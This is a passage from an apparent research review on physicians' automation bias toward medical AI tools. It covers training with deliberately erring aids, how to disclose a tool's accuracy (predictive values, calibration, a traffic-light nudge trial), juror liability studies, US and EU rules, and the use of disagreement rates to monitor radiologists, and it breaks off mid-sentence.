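Bahner and colleagues see this precision as desirable because people should distrust only the part of a system that fails. But it makes training more laborious, since each kind of failure needs its own practice. A radiologist who has practised dismissing false marks on mammograms may be no better at finding cancers that the tool fails to mark.

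In a later experiment, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant with automation that was fully reliable, prone to missing faults or prone to misdiagnosing them. In a test a week later, those who had trained with automation that missed faults showed very strong automation bias when it made a wrong diagnosis instead. Participants also made many more errors when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one.

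#### One early mistake

Exposure to an aid's errors does sometimes stop people from following wrong advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran a larger experiment in which the early and later failures were of the same kind. Eighty-eight engineering students used a similar life-support simulation. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. It then made either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before giving a wrong one, and the researchers counted how many students followed that wrong diagnosis.

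| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early mistake reduced the share of students who followed wrong advice from 20% to 5%. This is the best evidence that exposure to errors can help people catch more of them. It is consistent with the Berlin laboratory's other results because the researchers tested these students on a kind of error they had already seen.

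The table also suggests that the benefit might fade. After five correct diagnoses, the students who had seen a failure did much better than the others (none against six), but after 20 the two groups were nearly level (two against three). These numbers are far too small to establish a trend, and the researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses. Their data on checking suggest instead that the benefit lasts. Students who had seen an early failure checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the rest, and this gap lasted throughout the two-hour session even though their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

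Checking more readings does not always prevent people from following wrong advice. Of the 11 students who followed it, five had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. When the researchers immediately stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, four of the five could not report it correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the gauge had shown it to be much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

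Similarly, a physician might open the original record before signing an AI-written summary because the protocol requires it, but take in nothing. This would still appear as a check in a log of opened records. An instructor could learn more by asking the physician what the last potassium result was.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic than these results. It concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This can be reconciled with the later experiment, which Manzey also worked on, because exposure to failures there made the error rarer but did not prevent it. The practice that helped also involved a system that failed, whereas practice with a system that always works makes people complacent.

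### Experience without feedback

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians can learn from results alone that an AI system is wrong. If they can, everyday use of the system might teach them to catch its errors without special training.

One experiment had 105 doctors and another had 118, all recruited online. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically. After the last patient, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

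| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both kinds of patient | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients: share treated | 89% | 78% |
| "High sensitivity" patients: average rating | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| "Low sensitivity" patients: share treated | 56% | 37% |
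| "Low sensitivity" patients: average rating | 51 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the doctors treated the "high sensitivity" patients more often and believed the drug worked better for them. In the second, they also failed to notice that the drug did not work at all. Their ratings barely differed between the experiments, even though the drug's real effect fell from 50 to zero. The ratings seem to reflect the expectations set by the AI's labels far more than what happened to the patients.

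DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) attributes this to "professional laziness". That seems unfair, because to discover that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to track four recovery rates at once, for treated and untreated patients under each label. The doctors' own decisions made this harder. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, which left very few untreated patients for comparison. Recoveries were also common, so the drug usually appeared to work.

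In the same experiment, the doctors left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and still rated the useless drug at 47, so having too few untreated patients cannot be the whole explanation. Viñas told DHInsights that training in critical thinking has reduced this kind of error, which psychologists call a causal illusion. Such training would probably teach people to ask what happens to patients who do not get the drug.

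The task was artificial because the doctors had only the label and the outcome to go on, whereas a real physician would know the patient's history and could examine them. Vinas and colleagues also did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI system, and they acknowledge that participants probably assumed someone had. They did not independently verify that participants recruited online were doctors. But these doctors received faster and more complete feedback on outcomes than most physicians get, and they still did not learn that the labels were wrong.

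In the Berlin experiments, unlike the Vinas experiments, each mistake was visible by itself. When a student in the simulated spacecraft ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red. Participants in the Vinas experiments could not tell from any single patient that a label was wrong, because some patients recover without treatment and some treated patients do not. Much of medicine is like the Vinas experiments. If a patient gets better after an unnecessary antibiotic, the physician has no reason to doubt the system that recommended it.

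Physicians in training therefore need someone to tell them which AI outputs were wrong. They would learn little from an exercise that shows only how the patient fared, or from months of ordinary work with the system. A hospital could provide some of the missing feedback by sending physicians the final diagnosis and the AI's original output for patients they saw weeks earlier.

In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their judgements of the system's reliability predicted how differently they treated the two kinds of patient. A course might therefore make physicians more sceptical about AI on a questionnaire without changing what they do.

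### Would the benefit transfer to physicians, and would it last?

The Berlin students resembled clinicians in some ways. They supervised a system that was usually right, had other work at the same time, and could check its advice against the original data if they made the effort. They also knew their simulated plant well after hours of training on it.

But their checks were much more conclusive than most checks a physician can make. The simulation had nine possible faults, and two to four readings were enough to confirm or rule out most of them. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the readings unequivocally contradicted a wrong diagnosis. A radiologist who doubts an AI system's interpretation of a mammogram can only look at the same image again, and may still be unsure. A physician who doubts an AI system's diagnosis may need a biopsy to find out whether it is correct.

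The results should therefore transfer best to tasks in which clinicians can check the AI's output by looking something up, such as comparing an AI-written summary with the laboratory results or a suggested drug dose with a reference. Exposure to errors could plausibly make clinicians do these checks more often. When catching an error depends on expert perception or judgement, a physician who checks more may become more hesitant without catching more errors. The physicians in Japan had a reason to examine every list, and they still accepted 64 of the 100 wrong ones.

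The students also had no experience with the aid before training, so one failure made up a large part of what they knew about it. A physician who has used a tool for two years has seen thousands of outputs, so one planted error in a simulation lab, where errors are expected, may do little to change their view of it.

Evidence on how long the effect lasts is even more limited. Manzey and colleagues followed their students for only two hours after the early failure. They point out that complacency in real work develops over months and years, while a laboratory experiment has to reproduce it in an afternoon. In the experiment that waited a week, the differences in trust created by training disappeared during the test. This does not prove that the training had worn off, because trust is only an attitude, and the students in the 2012 experiment kept checking while their trust recovered, but it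 also gives no reason to assume that one session a year would be enough.

### The trial that would settle it

None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to practise on AI errors or not. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes similar training, in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. The study piloted the exercise, so it does not show whether students who take it catch more errors than students who don't.

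A trial that could answer the question would need at least four groups of physicians:

- no training
- teaching and a warning
- teaching, a warning and practice with an AI system that is always right
- teaching, a warning and the same amount of practice with a system that is sometimes wrong, with feedback after each case

The group whose system is always right is needed to tell whether an improvement came from encountering errors or from getting used to the software. Comparison with the untrained group would show whether teaching has any effect, which the trial in Pakistan could not establish.

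All four groups would then take the same test of, say, 40 cases. The AI's output would be wrong in four of them, two with a kind of error covered in practice and two with a kind that was not. The main result would be the share of those four errors that each group caught. The researchers would also need to count how often physicians overrode correct outputs, because a group that had only become more suspicious of the AI would have a high catch rate too.

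Even a small rise in wrongful overrides could cancel the benefit of training. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases, training that raises the share of errors physicians catch from 50% to 65% prevents 1.5 errors per 100 cases, assuming physicians correct the errors they catch. If it also raises the share of correct outputs they wrongly override from 6% to 7.7%, it adds about 1.5 errors per 100 cases.

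A trial would need about 67 physicians per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement in the catch rate, if answers from the same physician are moderately similar. Detecting the rise in wrongful overrides would take nearly 100 per group, even on the generous assumption that each physician's answers are independent. The trial in Pakistan had 22 physicians per group and the one in Japan had ten. A trial of that size could show a large improvement in the catch rate but miss an increase in wrongful overrides that cancels out the benefit.

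To test retention, researchers would repeat the test with new cases, perhaps after three months and again after a year. The physicians should use AI at work as usual in the meantime, because the training has to remain effective after a long run of correct outputs. Physicians who know they are being tested may still check more carefully than they do at the end of a night shift, so the researchers would also want to measure how many errors they catch in their ordinary work.

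## Telling physicians how accurate an AI system is

Practice can teach physicians what an AI error looks like, but they also need to know how often to expect one. Accuracy disclosure can tell them, and it costs far less than an hour in a simulation lab because a hospital can show the same statement on every physician's screen. Choosing which number to show is harder. A single overall percentage is the easiest to quote, but it is also easy to misread.

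### What "95% accurate" can mean

Overall accuracy is the share of cases that a tool gets right. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 patients for a disease that 1% of them have. It flags 90% of those with the disease and clears 95% of those without it.

| | Tool flags the patient | Tool clears the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Patient does not have the disease | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
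| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The tool is right about 9,495 of the 10,000 patients, so its vendor can truthfully call it 95% accurate. Four narrower measures come from the same table:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags (90 of 100, or 90%).
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the tool clears (9,405 of 9,900, or 95%).
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right (90 of 585, or 15%).
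- Negative predictive value is the share of clear results that are right (9,405 of 9,415, or 99.9%).

A physician reading a result does not yet know whether the patient is ill, so the two predictive values matter most. About 85% of this tool's flags are false alarms, while only about 0.1% of its clear results are wrong. A physician who hears "95% accurate" and applies that figure to every output will trust the flags far too much and the clear results slightly too little.

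Overall accuracy can also make a useless tool look excellent. If 100 of 10,000 patients had a disease, a program that cleared all 10,000 without examining any of them would be right 99% of the time.

The false alarms do not mean that the tool is badly made. Most diseases are uncommon, as Knowable Magazine points out, so any test meets far more people without the disease than with it and has more opportunities to raise a false alarm. The positive predictive value therefore depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

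Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If a specialist clinic where 20% of patients had the disease used the same tool, the tool's overall accuracy would barely change, but the patients it flagged would be far more likely to have the disease.

| Patients with the disease | Overall accuracy | Flags that are wrong | Clear results that are wrong |
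|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 85% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 94% | 18% | 2.6% |

The flags are useful even at 1% prevalence, because a flag raises the chance that the patient has the disease to 15%. A physician who dismissed every flag would be right 85% of the time but would miss all 90 patients whose disease the tool had detected. A 15% chance easily justifies a second look at the scan, though perhaps not a biopsy.

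Physicians using this tool should therefore reject most of the flags after a closer look, but almost none of the clear results. They could not work this out if they were told only that the tool is "95% accurate".

### Why a vendor's figure may not hold locally

Vendors measure accuracy on a particular set of past cases. A hospital's own patients may differ in how many have the disease and how advanced it is. If the vendor tested its tool mostly on large tumours, the tool's sensitivity will probably be lower in a screening clinic that sees small ones. A different scanner can produce images with different contrast or noise. The tool may also do worse for a group of patients who were rare in its test data, and this may not show in the overall figure because the group is small. When the vendor updates the software, figures from the old version may no longer apply.

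An AI tool's accuracy can vary considerably with the mix of scans it is used on. Nina Kottler gives the example of a tool that is 95% accurate overall but wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. Suppose patients moved in 5% of the vendor's test scans. Those scans would account for 1.5 of the 5 errors in every 100 scans, and the tool would be wrong on about 3.7% of the rest. In an emergency department where 20% of patients move, perhaps because they are in pain or confused, the same tool would be wrong on about 9% of scans, so its accuracy would be about 91% instead of 95%.

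A hospital could measure the tool's accuracy on its own patients, but some measures are hard to obtain. To estimate the positive predictive value, it only has to find out what happened to the patients the tool flagged. To estimate sensitivity, it also has to find the patients the tool missed, who in the worked example are ten people among the 9,415 with clear results. The hospital would have to re-examine thousands of scans or wait, possibly for years, for the missed disease to become apparent.

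Even then, the estimate would be rough. If the tool flagged 90 of 100 patients with the disease, its true sensitivity would probably be between about 83% and 94%. For a subgroup that made up a tenth of the patients, the estimate would be based on only about ten cases of disease. Small hospitals would need to pool their data with others that use the same tool, and preferably the same scanner.

An outdated figure can also outlive the performance it describes, as the 96% did in the heart-sound experiment.

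### Overall figures, figures by kind of case, and scores for single cases

Hospitals can disclose accuracy at three levels of detail.

| Disclosure | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall figure | "Right in 95% of cases" | Cheap, and easy to remember | Identical for every patient |
| Figure for a kind of case | "Wrong on 30% of scans blurred by movement" | Shows physicians where to look harder | Needs enough cases of each kind, and physicians have to remember it |
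| Score for the single case | "70% confident in this finding" | Arrives with the output it concerns | Misleading if the scores do not match how often the tool is right |

Telling physicians a tool's overall accuracy can correct a belief that it is nearly infallible or nearly worthless. It cannot help them identify which outputs are wrong, because the figure is the same for every output. Accuracy figures for particular kinds of case can help with this if physicians can recognise those cases. For example, they can see blurring from movement on a scan. A warning that the tool fails on scans from one version of a scanner's software would be harder to use, unless the hospital displayed the version next to the result.

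Kottler herself doubts that radiologists can remember enough of these figures. She tells Knowable Magazine that nobody can know the intricacies of several AI systems at once, so tools should report a confidence estimate with each evaluation instead of a yes or no.

Such an estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning the tool is right in about 70% of the cases it scores at 70%. A score that is well calibrated on the vendor's data can be badly calibrated in a hospital with different patients. The score also usually comes from the same software as the output, so if the software marks a rib as a nodule, it may give that mistake as high a score as a real finding.

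### Whether disclosure changes decisions

Research on laypeople provides some early evidence that stating a model's accuracy can change how people use it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments in which people made predictions with help from a model. They measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often participants changed a prediction to match the model's. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the observed accuracy.

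These experiments predate today's language models, and the participants were not clinicians. Their results still suggest that people weigh a disclosed accuracy figure against their own experience with a system. In medicine, a stated figure could be valuable because experience is a poor guide to accuracy, as the Vinas experiments showed.

#### The 2026 nudge trial

The best evidence on disclosure to physicians comes from Qazi and colleagues' trial of prompts, posted as a preprint in June 2026. The trial randomised 72 physicians with previous AI training to two groups. All worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues, which the researchers call a nudge.

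The first cue was ChatGPT's overall diagnostic accuracy on standard medical datasets. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three language models from different companies each generated a confidence score for the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. According to the trial's registration by Qazi and colleagues, red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's overall accuracy, and orange meant that it was above that but below 100%. Green meant that all three scores were 100%, and even then a standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

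Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group that saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is about half of the 14 points by which planted errors lowered physicians' scores in the research group's earlier trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The confidence interval is also wide, so the true benefit could be anywhere from very important to too small for most hospitals to bother with.

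The trial cannot show whether the accuracy statement contributed to the gain, because every physician in the treatment group saw both the statement and the traffic light. The statement might have produced the whole gain by making physicians more careful, or the traffic light might have produced all of it. The second explanation seems closer to the truth, because the statement was the same for all six cases and could not help a physician find the three with errors, whereas a red light could. The trial in Japan is also a reason for caution about general prompts, since asking physicians to question every AI output did not improve their diagnoses.

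To separate the effects of the two cues, the researchers would have needed four groups: one shown neither cue, one shown only the statement, one shown only the rating, and one shown both. Half of the 72 physicians would then have seen the statement. If the cues worked independently, the researchers could have estimated the statement's effect about as precisely as that of the combined nudge, without recruiting more physicians. But with a margin of error of about six points either way, they would probably have missed a small benefit.

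The traffic light may also have worked better in the trial than it would in a clinic. People had planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, and the same version of ChatGPT was one of the three models that rated the recommendations. A model is probably more likely to detect a planted error than one it made itself. If all three models tend to make the same mistake, they could all rate the same wrong diagnosis highly.

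A recommendation marked with a red light can still be more likely right than wrong. If ChatGPT's overall accuracy were 80%, a recommendation with an average rating of 75% would appear in red, but it would be right three times out of four if the rating were well calibrated. A physician who overrode every red recommendation would reject a lot of good advice. The overall difference in scores does not show whether this happened, because a physician can score higher by rejecting more errors, by making better use of correct recommendations, or by gaining more from one than they lose on the other.

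#### Probabilities and explanations on the same screen

Physicians rarely see a confidence score by itself, since a language model usually gives reasons as well. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how confidence scores and explanations interact. All 257 participants were medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital, although the paper often refers to them as physicians.

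Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. The student first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions without help. Some students saw one recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Half of each group also read an explanation.

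Explanations raised students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The advice was usually right, so explanations raised accuracy overall, by about 3.3 points. Explanations of wrong advice did more harm when the AI showed probabilities (6.6 points) than when it named a single drug (3.1 points), although probabilities might have been expected to protect students from bad advice.

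The 6.6 and 3.1 points measure what an explanation adds within each format, so they don't show whether students did better or worse with a probability alone. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a 70% rating leaves readers unsure and a fluent explanation then persuades them to side with the AI. Students changed their answers as if they believed explained advice was 79% accurate when it was wrong and 88% accurate when it was right.

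Explanations did the most harm to students who knew the most and were appropriately unsure of themselves, lowering their accuracy by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues therefore propose showing explanations only when the AI is very confident, or mainly to less competent users. They estimate that the better of these policies would be worth $2.59 billion a year, compared with $1.82 billion for explaining everything. These figures deserve little weight because they extrapolate from students' answers to test questions to an assumed 500 million diagnoses worldwide. The finding about the best students is worth testing in qualified physicians, who know more and so could be harmed more.

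The form of an explanation also seems to matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists performed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when it gave a differential diagnosis, the list of competing possibilities that physicians are used to. Neither lists of alternatives nor probabilities reliably make readers more sceptical, though one might expect both to express doubt. A hospital that adds a confidence score to a tool should therefore test the whole screen, including the explanation, with the people who will use it.

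### Whether jurors take error rates into account

As in the thyroid example, a physician who overrides a flag that turns out to be right may be sued, even if most of the tool's flags are wrong. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in May 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested whether disclosing a tool's error rates would change how people judge such a case.

2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes a study in which 1,334 US adults read about two patients, one with bleeding in the brain and one with lung cancer, whose radiologists had missed the abnormality and were being sued. Participants then judged only whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

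The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI, and some participants also learned an error rate. The false omission rate is the share of a tool's negative results that are wrong (0.1% in the screening example above), and the false discovery rate is the share of its positive results that are wrong (85% in that example).

| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
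|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing, and 1% of its clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed. They judged a radiologist whose AI had also missed it about the same as one who used no AI. In a fifth condition, the AI found the abnormality but participants learned that half of its flags were wrong, which also made them more lenient.

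Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people imagine AI "is magic and gets everything perfect" and feel more sympathy for the radiologist once they know that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the fifth condition, but it fits the third row of the table less well because a tool whose clear results are 99% right sounds very good. Participants in that condition may have reasoned that the bleeding must have been hard to see if such a reliable tool had also missed it.

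The two explanations lead to different predictions about more accurate tools. If disclosure helps by showing that AI is fallible, almost any error rate should protect a radiologist who overrides a flag. If jurors reason from the number itself, disclosing that only 2% of a tool's flags are wrong could hurt the radiologist. The experiment tested only one value of each rate, so its results don't show which explanation is right. A physician using a tool like the one in the screening example would have a strong argument under either explanation, since 85% of that tool's flags are false alarms.

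Participants read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear much more about a case and deliberate together. Both radiologists in the experiment had missed a disease, so it did not test how people judge a physician who accepted a false flag and sent a healthy patient for surgery. It also did not test whether physicians would make better override decisions if they knew that a jury would hear the error rates. In a later experiment with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group studied how the radiologist used the AI, reasoning that jurors may care about this as well as how good the AI was.

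### What the law requires

In the United States, federal health record rules have required some developers to disclose how their AI systems perform, but that requirement is ending. ONC (2024), the federal office that certifies health record software, introduced it in a rule known as HTI-1. Developers who supplied a tool that makes predictions about patients as part of certified software had to provide a set of "source attributes", often called a model card, describing how they had designed and tested it. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* gives the number of attributes as 31. The rule applied widely because certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

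On 28 October 2026 ONC published a new rule, HTI-5. From 28 December 2026, ONC no longer requires developers to supply the attributes or follow the accompanying rules on managing a predictive tool's risks. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC made the change because developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information. When ONC first proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

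ONC is probably right that few physicians read a list of 31 attributes between patients, but that is a poor reason to stop requiring developers to produce it. A hospital committee can use the list to decide whether to buy a tool, and can turn one or two of the figures into a statement that physicians will see. In the nudge trial, the accuracy cue sat at the top of the panel containing the AI's advice, where it was hard to miss. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement.

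Other duties remain under customer contracts, nondiscrimination laws and, for tools that count as medical devices, Food and Drug Administration requirements, according to National Law Review. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that hospitals will depend more on contracts for what certification used to guarantee. Large hospitals will probably manage this better than small ones, which have fewer lawyers and less bargaining power.

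The European Union has kept its requirements but postponed them. Article 13 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include most AI that needs outside approval as a medical device. Providers must make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must include in the instructions the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could affect it, such as a patient moving in the scanner. Where appropriate, they must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people.

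Article 13 of the Act does not require a system to explain each output to a physician, although Khanna and colleagues describe the Act as mandating explanations. Article 13 also does not specify which accuracy measure to use. A vendor could report sensitivity and specificity and leave the hospital to calculate how many flags will be wrong among its own patients.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, which in medicine is usually a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital could formally comply while its physicians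 miss most of the system's errors.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these articles. They will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the new dates cover the whole part of the Act that contains these three articles.

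Tools on the market before the relevant date generally have to meet the new requirements only if their design later changes significantly, so some could remain exempt for years. A hospital that buys a tool now can write Article 13's requirements into the contract. It would also be wise to require notice of every software update, with new accuracy figures for each.

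## What a physician's disagreement rate with an AI can show

Once a hospital knows how accurate a tool is, it can compare that figure with how often each physician accepts the tool's output. In Knowable Magazine, Nina Kottler recommends that radiology departments track how often each radiologist agrees with the AI and step in when someone agrees too often or too rarely. For example, she says someone should talk to a radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that the department knows is only 95% accurate.

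The rule is attractive because the department does not have to find out which outputs were wrong. It already has the AI's outputs and the radiologists' reports, and a computer can count the differences. But the rule makes four assumptions:

- The tool is 95% accurate on this radiologist's own cases.
- A good radiologist would disagree with such a tool about 5% of the time.
- A hundred cases are enough to measure the rate.
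- A radiologist who disagrees at the right rate is overriding the right outputs.

The same AI tool can be more accurate for one physician than for a colleague, so a single target disagreement rate would not suit both. For example, a tool that does badly on blurred scans will make more errors for a radiologist in the emergency department than for one whose patients lie still.

### How often a good physician should disagree

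The calculation is simplest for a yes/no question, such as whether a scan shows a blood clot, when the physician answers without seeing the AI's output. The physician and the AI agree if both are right or both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer. They disagree only when one of them is right and the other is wrong.

Call the AI's accuracy *a* and the physician's unaided accuracy *h*. If their errors are independent, meaning that the cases one gets wrong are no harder than average for the other, then:

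Disagreement rate = *a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)

If an AI is 95% accurate, a physician is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, only the AI is right in 9.5% of cases and only the physician is right in 4.5%. They therefore disagree in 14% of cases, nearly three times the rate that Kottler's rule implies. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the equivalent formula for agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that even two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree in only 90.5% of cases.

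Errors often overlap because some scans are hard for everyone. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5 of 100 scans and the physician on 10. If the AI's 5 errors are all among the physician's 10, the two disagree on 5 scans. If no errors overlap, they disagree on 15. If *a* is the AI's error rate and *h* is the physician's, the disagreement rate lies between |*a* − *h*| and the smaller of *a* + *h* and 2 − *a* − *h*.

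| Physician's unaided accuracy | Lowest possible disagreement with a 95% accurate AI | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 0% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| 80% | 15% | 23% | 25% |

A physician who never makes a mistake would therefore disagree with the AI on about 5% of scans. A physician who is 90% accurate could have the same disagreement rate if they make all of the AI's mistakes and an equal number of others. A physician who is 95% accurate and makes exactly the same mistakes as the AI would never disagree with it, however carefully they read each scan.

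Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, expects people and AI to make different mistakes. In an example he gave Knowable Magazine, a tool detects 95% of lung nodules and radiologists detect 90%, but the radiologists still find some of the nodules the tool misses. Experiments by Geirhos and colleagues offer some support, as people and image-recognition software made the same mistakes only slightly more often than expected by chance. But the software dates from 2020 or earlier and the pictures showed everyday objects, so a hospital would have to measure how often its own tool and staff make the same mistakes.

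For other kinds of tool, the normal rate can be far higher. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. When a question has more than two possible answers, as with mammogram categories, the physician and the AI can also give different wrong answers, which adds disagreements that the yes/no formula leaves out.

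### The role of chance

Suppose a radiologist's true disagreement rate is exactly the 5% that the rule expects. In 100 cases she will disagree five times on average, but about 3.7% of the time she will disagree once or not at all. A department with 50 such radiologists would wrongly flag about two of them. If it repeated the check every month on 100 new cases, it would wrongly flag about 36% of them at least once a year.

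The check would also miss some of the radiologists it is meant to find. A radiologist whose true rate is 1% has a 26% chance of disagreeing at least twice in 100 cases and so escaping notice. Larger samples make the check much more accurate. If the department flagged anyone with ten or fewer disagreements in 500 cases, it would flag about 99% of radiologists with a true rate of 1% and almost none with a true rate of 5%.

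Collecting 500 cases can take years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, at eight sites of a large academic health system. After the tool arrived, radiologists read an average of 10.4 of the relevant scans a month, so 500 cases would take the average radiologist four years. The median was only 5.4 a month. By the time the department had enough cases, the vendor might have changed the software.

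Kottler proposes only a conversation, which is sensible given the weak evidence. Two unnecessary conversations in a department of 50 would do little harm, unlike two unjustified disciplinary cases.

### Flags and clear results

In the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists disagreed with the AI on 3.3% of scans, but the rate was much higher when the AI flagged a clot. It flagged one in about 11% of scans, and radiologists rejected about 16% of those flags. When it found no clot, they disagreed only about 2% of the time.

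A department needs both rates because a physician who overrides the wrong cases can still have a normal overall rate. Most flags from the screening tool in the previous section are false alarms, so a perfect physician would disagree with the tool in 5.1% of cases, almost always by rejecting a flag. A physician who accepted every flag and overrode 5% of the clear results at random would disagree in 4.7% of cases.

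Even separate rates can be hard to interpret. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the tool's flags in the first year but only 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several possible explanations, each of which would produce the same fall. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. The hospital's wish to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits may also have encouraged them to accept the flags.

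To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many of the rejected flags were real clots. Follow-up scans are of limited help. Only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days, and a clear follow-up scan does not prove that the first was clear, because a clot may have dissolved in between.

Disagreement can also fall because physicians get better at their own part of the work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool that gave a red alert when it found a likely error in a visit. Clinicians with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared, so they had fewer alerts to disagree with. The study could detect this because it recorded the share of visits that started with a red alert, not only the share that ended with one unresolved.

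Chance affects comparisons between colleagues, as it does Kottler's 100 cases. Some radiologists in the pulmonary embolism study rejected half of the flags, and others accepted nearly all of them. But a radiologist who reads the median number of scans sees only about seven flags a year. If her true rejection rate is 12%, she will reject none of them in about 41% of years, so some of the apparent spread in judgement is probably due to chance.

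### The right rate with the wrong overrides

A radiologist could satisfy Kottler's rule without looking at any scans by overriding every twentieth output. On a yes/no question, this would lower accuracy from 95% to 90.5%, because 19 in 20 of these overrides would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The disagreement rate combines the catch rate (*c*), the share of wrong outputs that the physician rejects, with the wrongful-override rate (*w*), the share of right outputs that the physician rejects:

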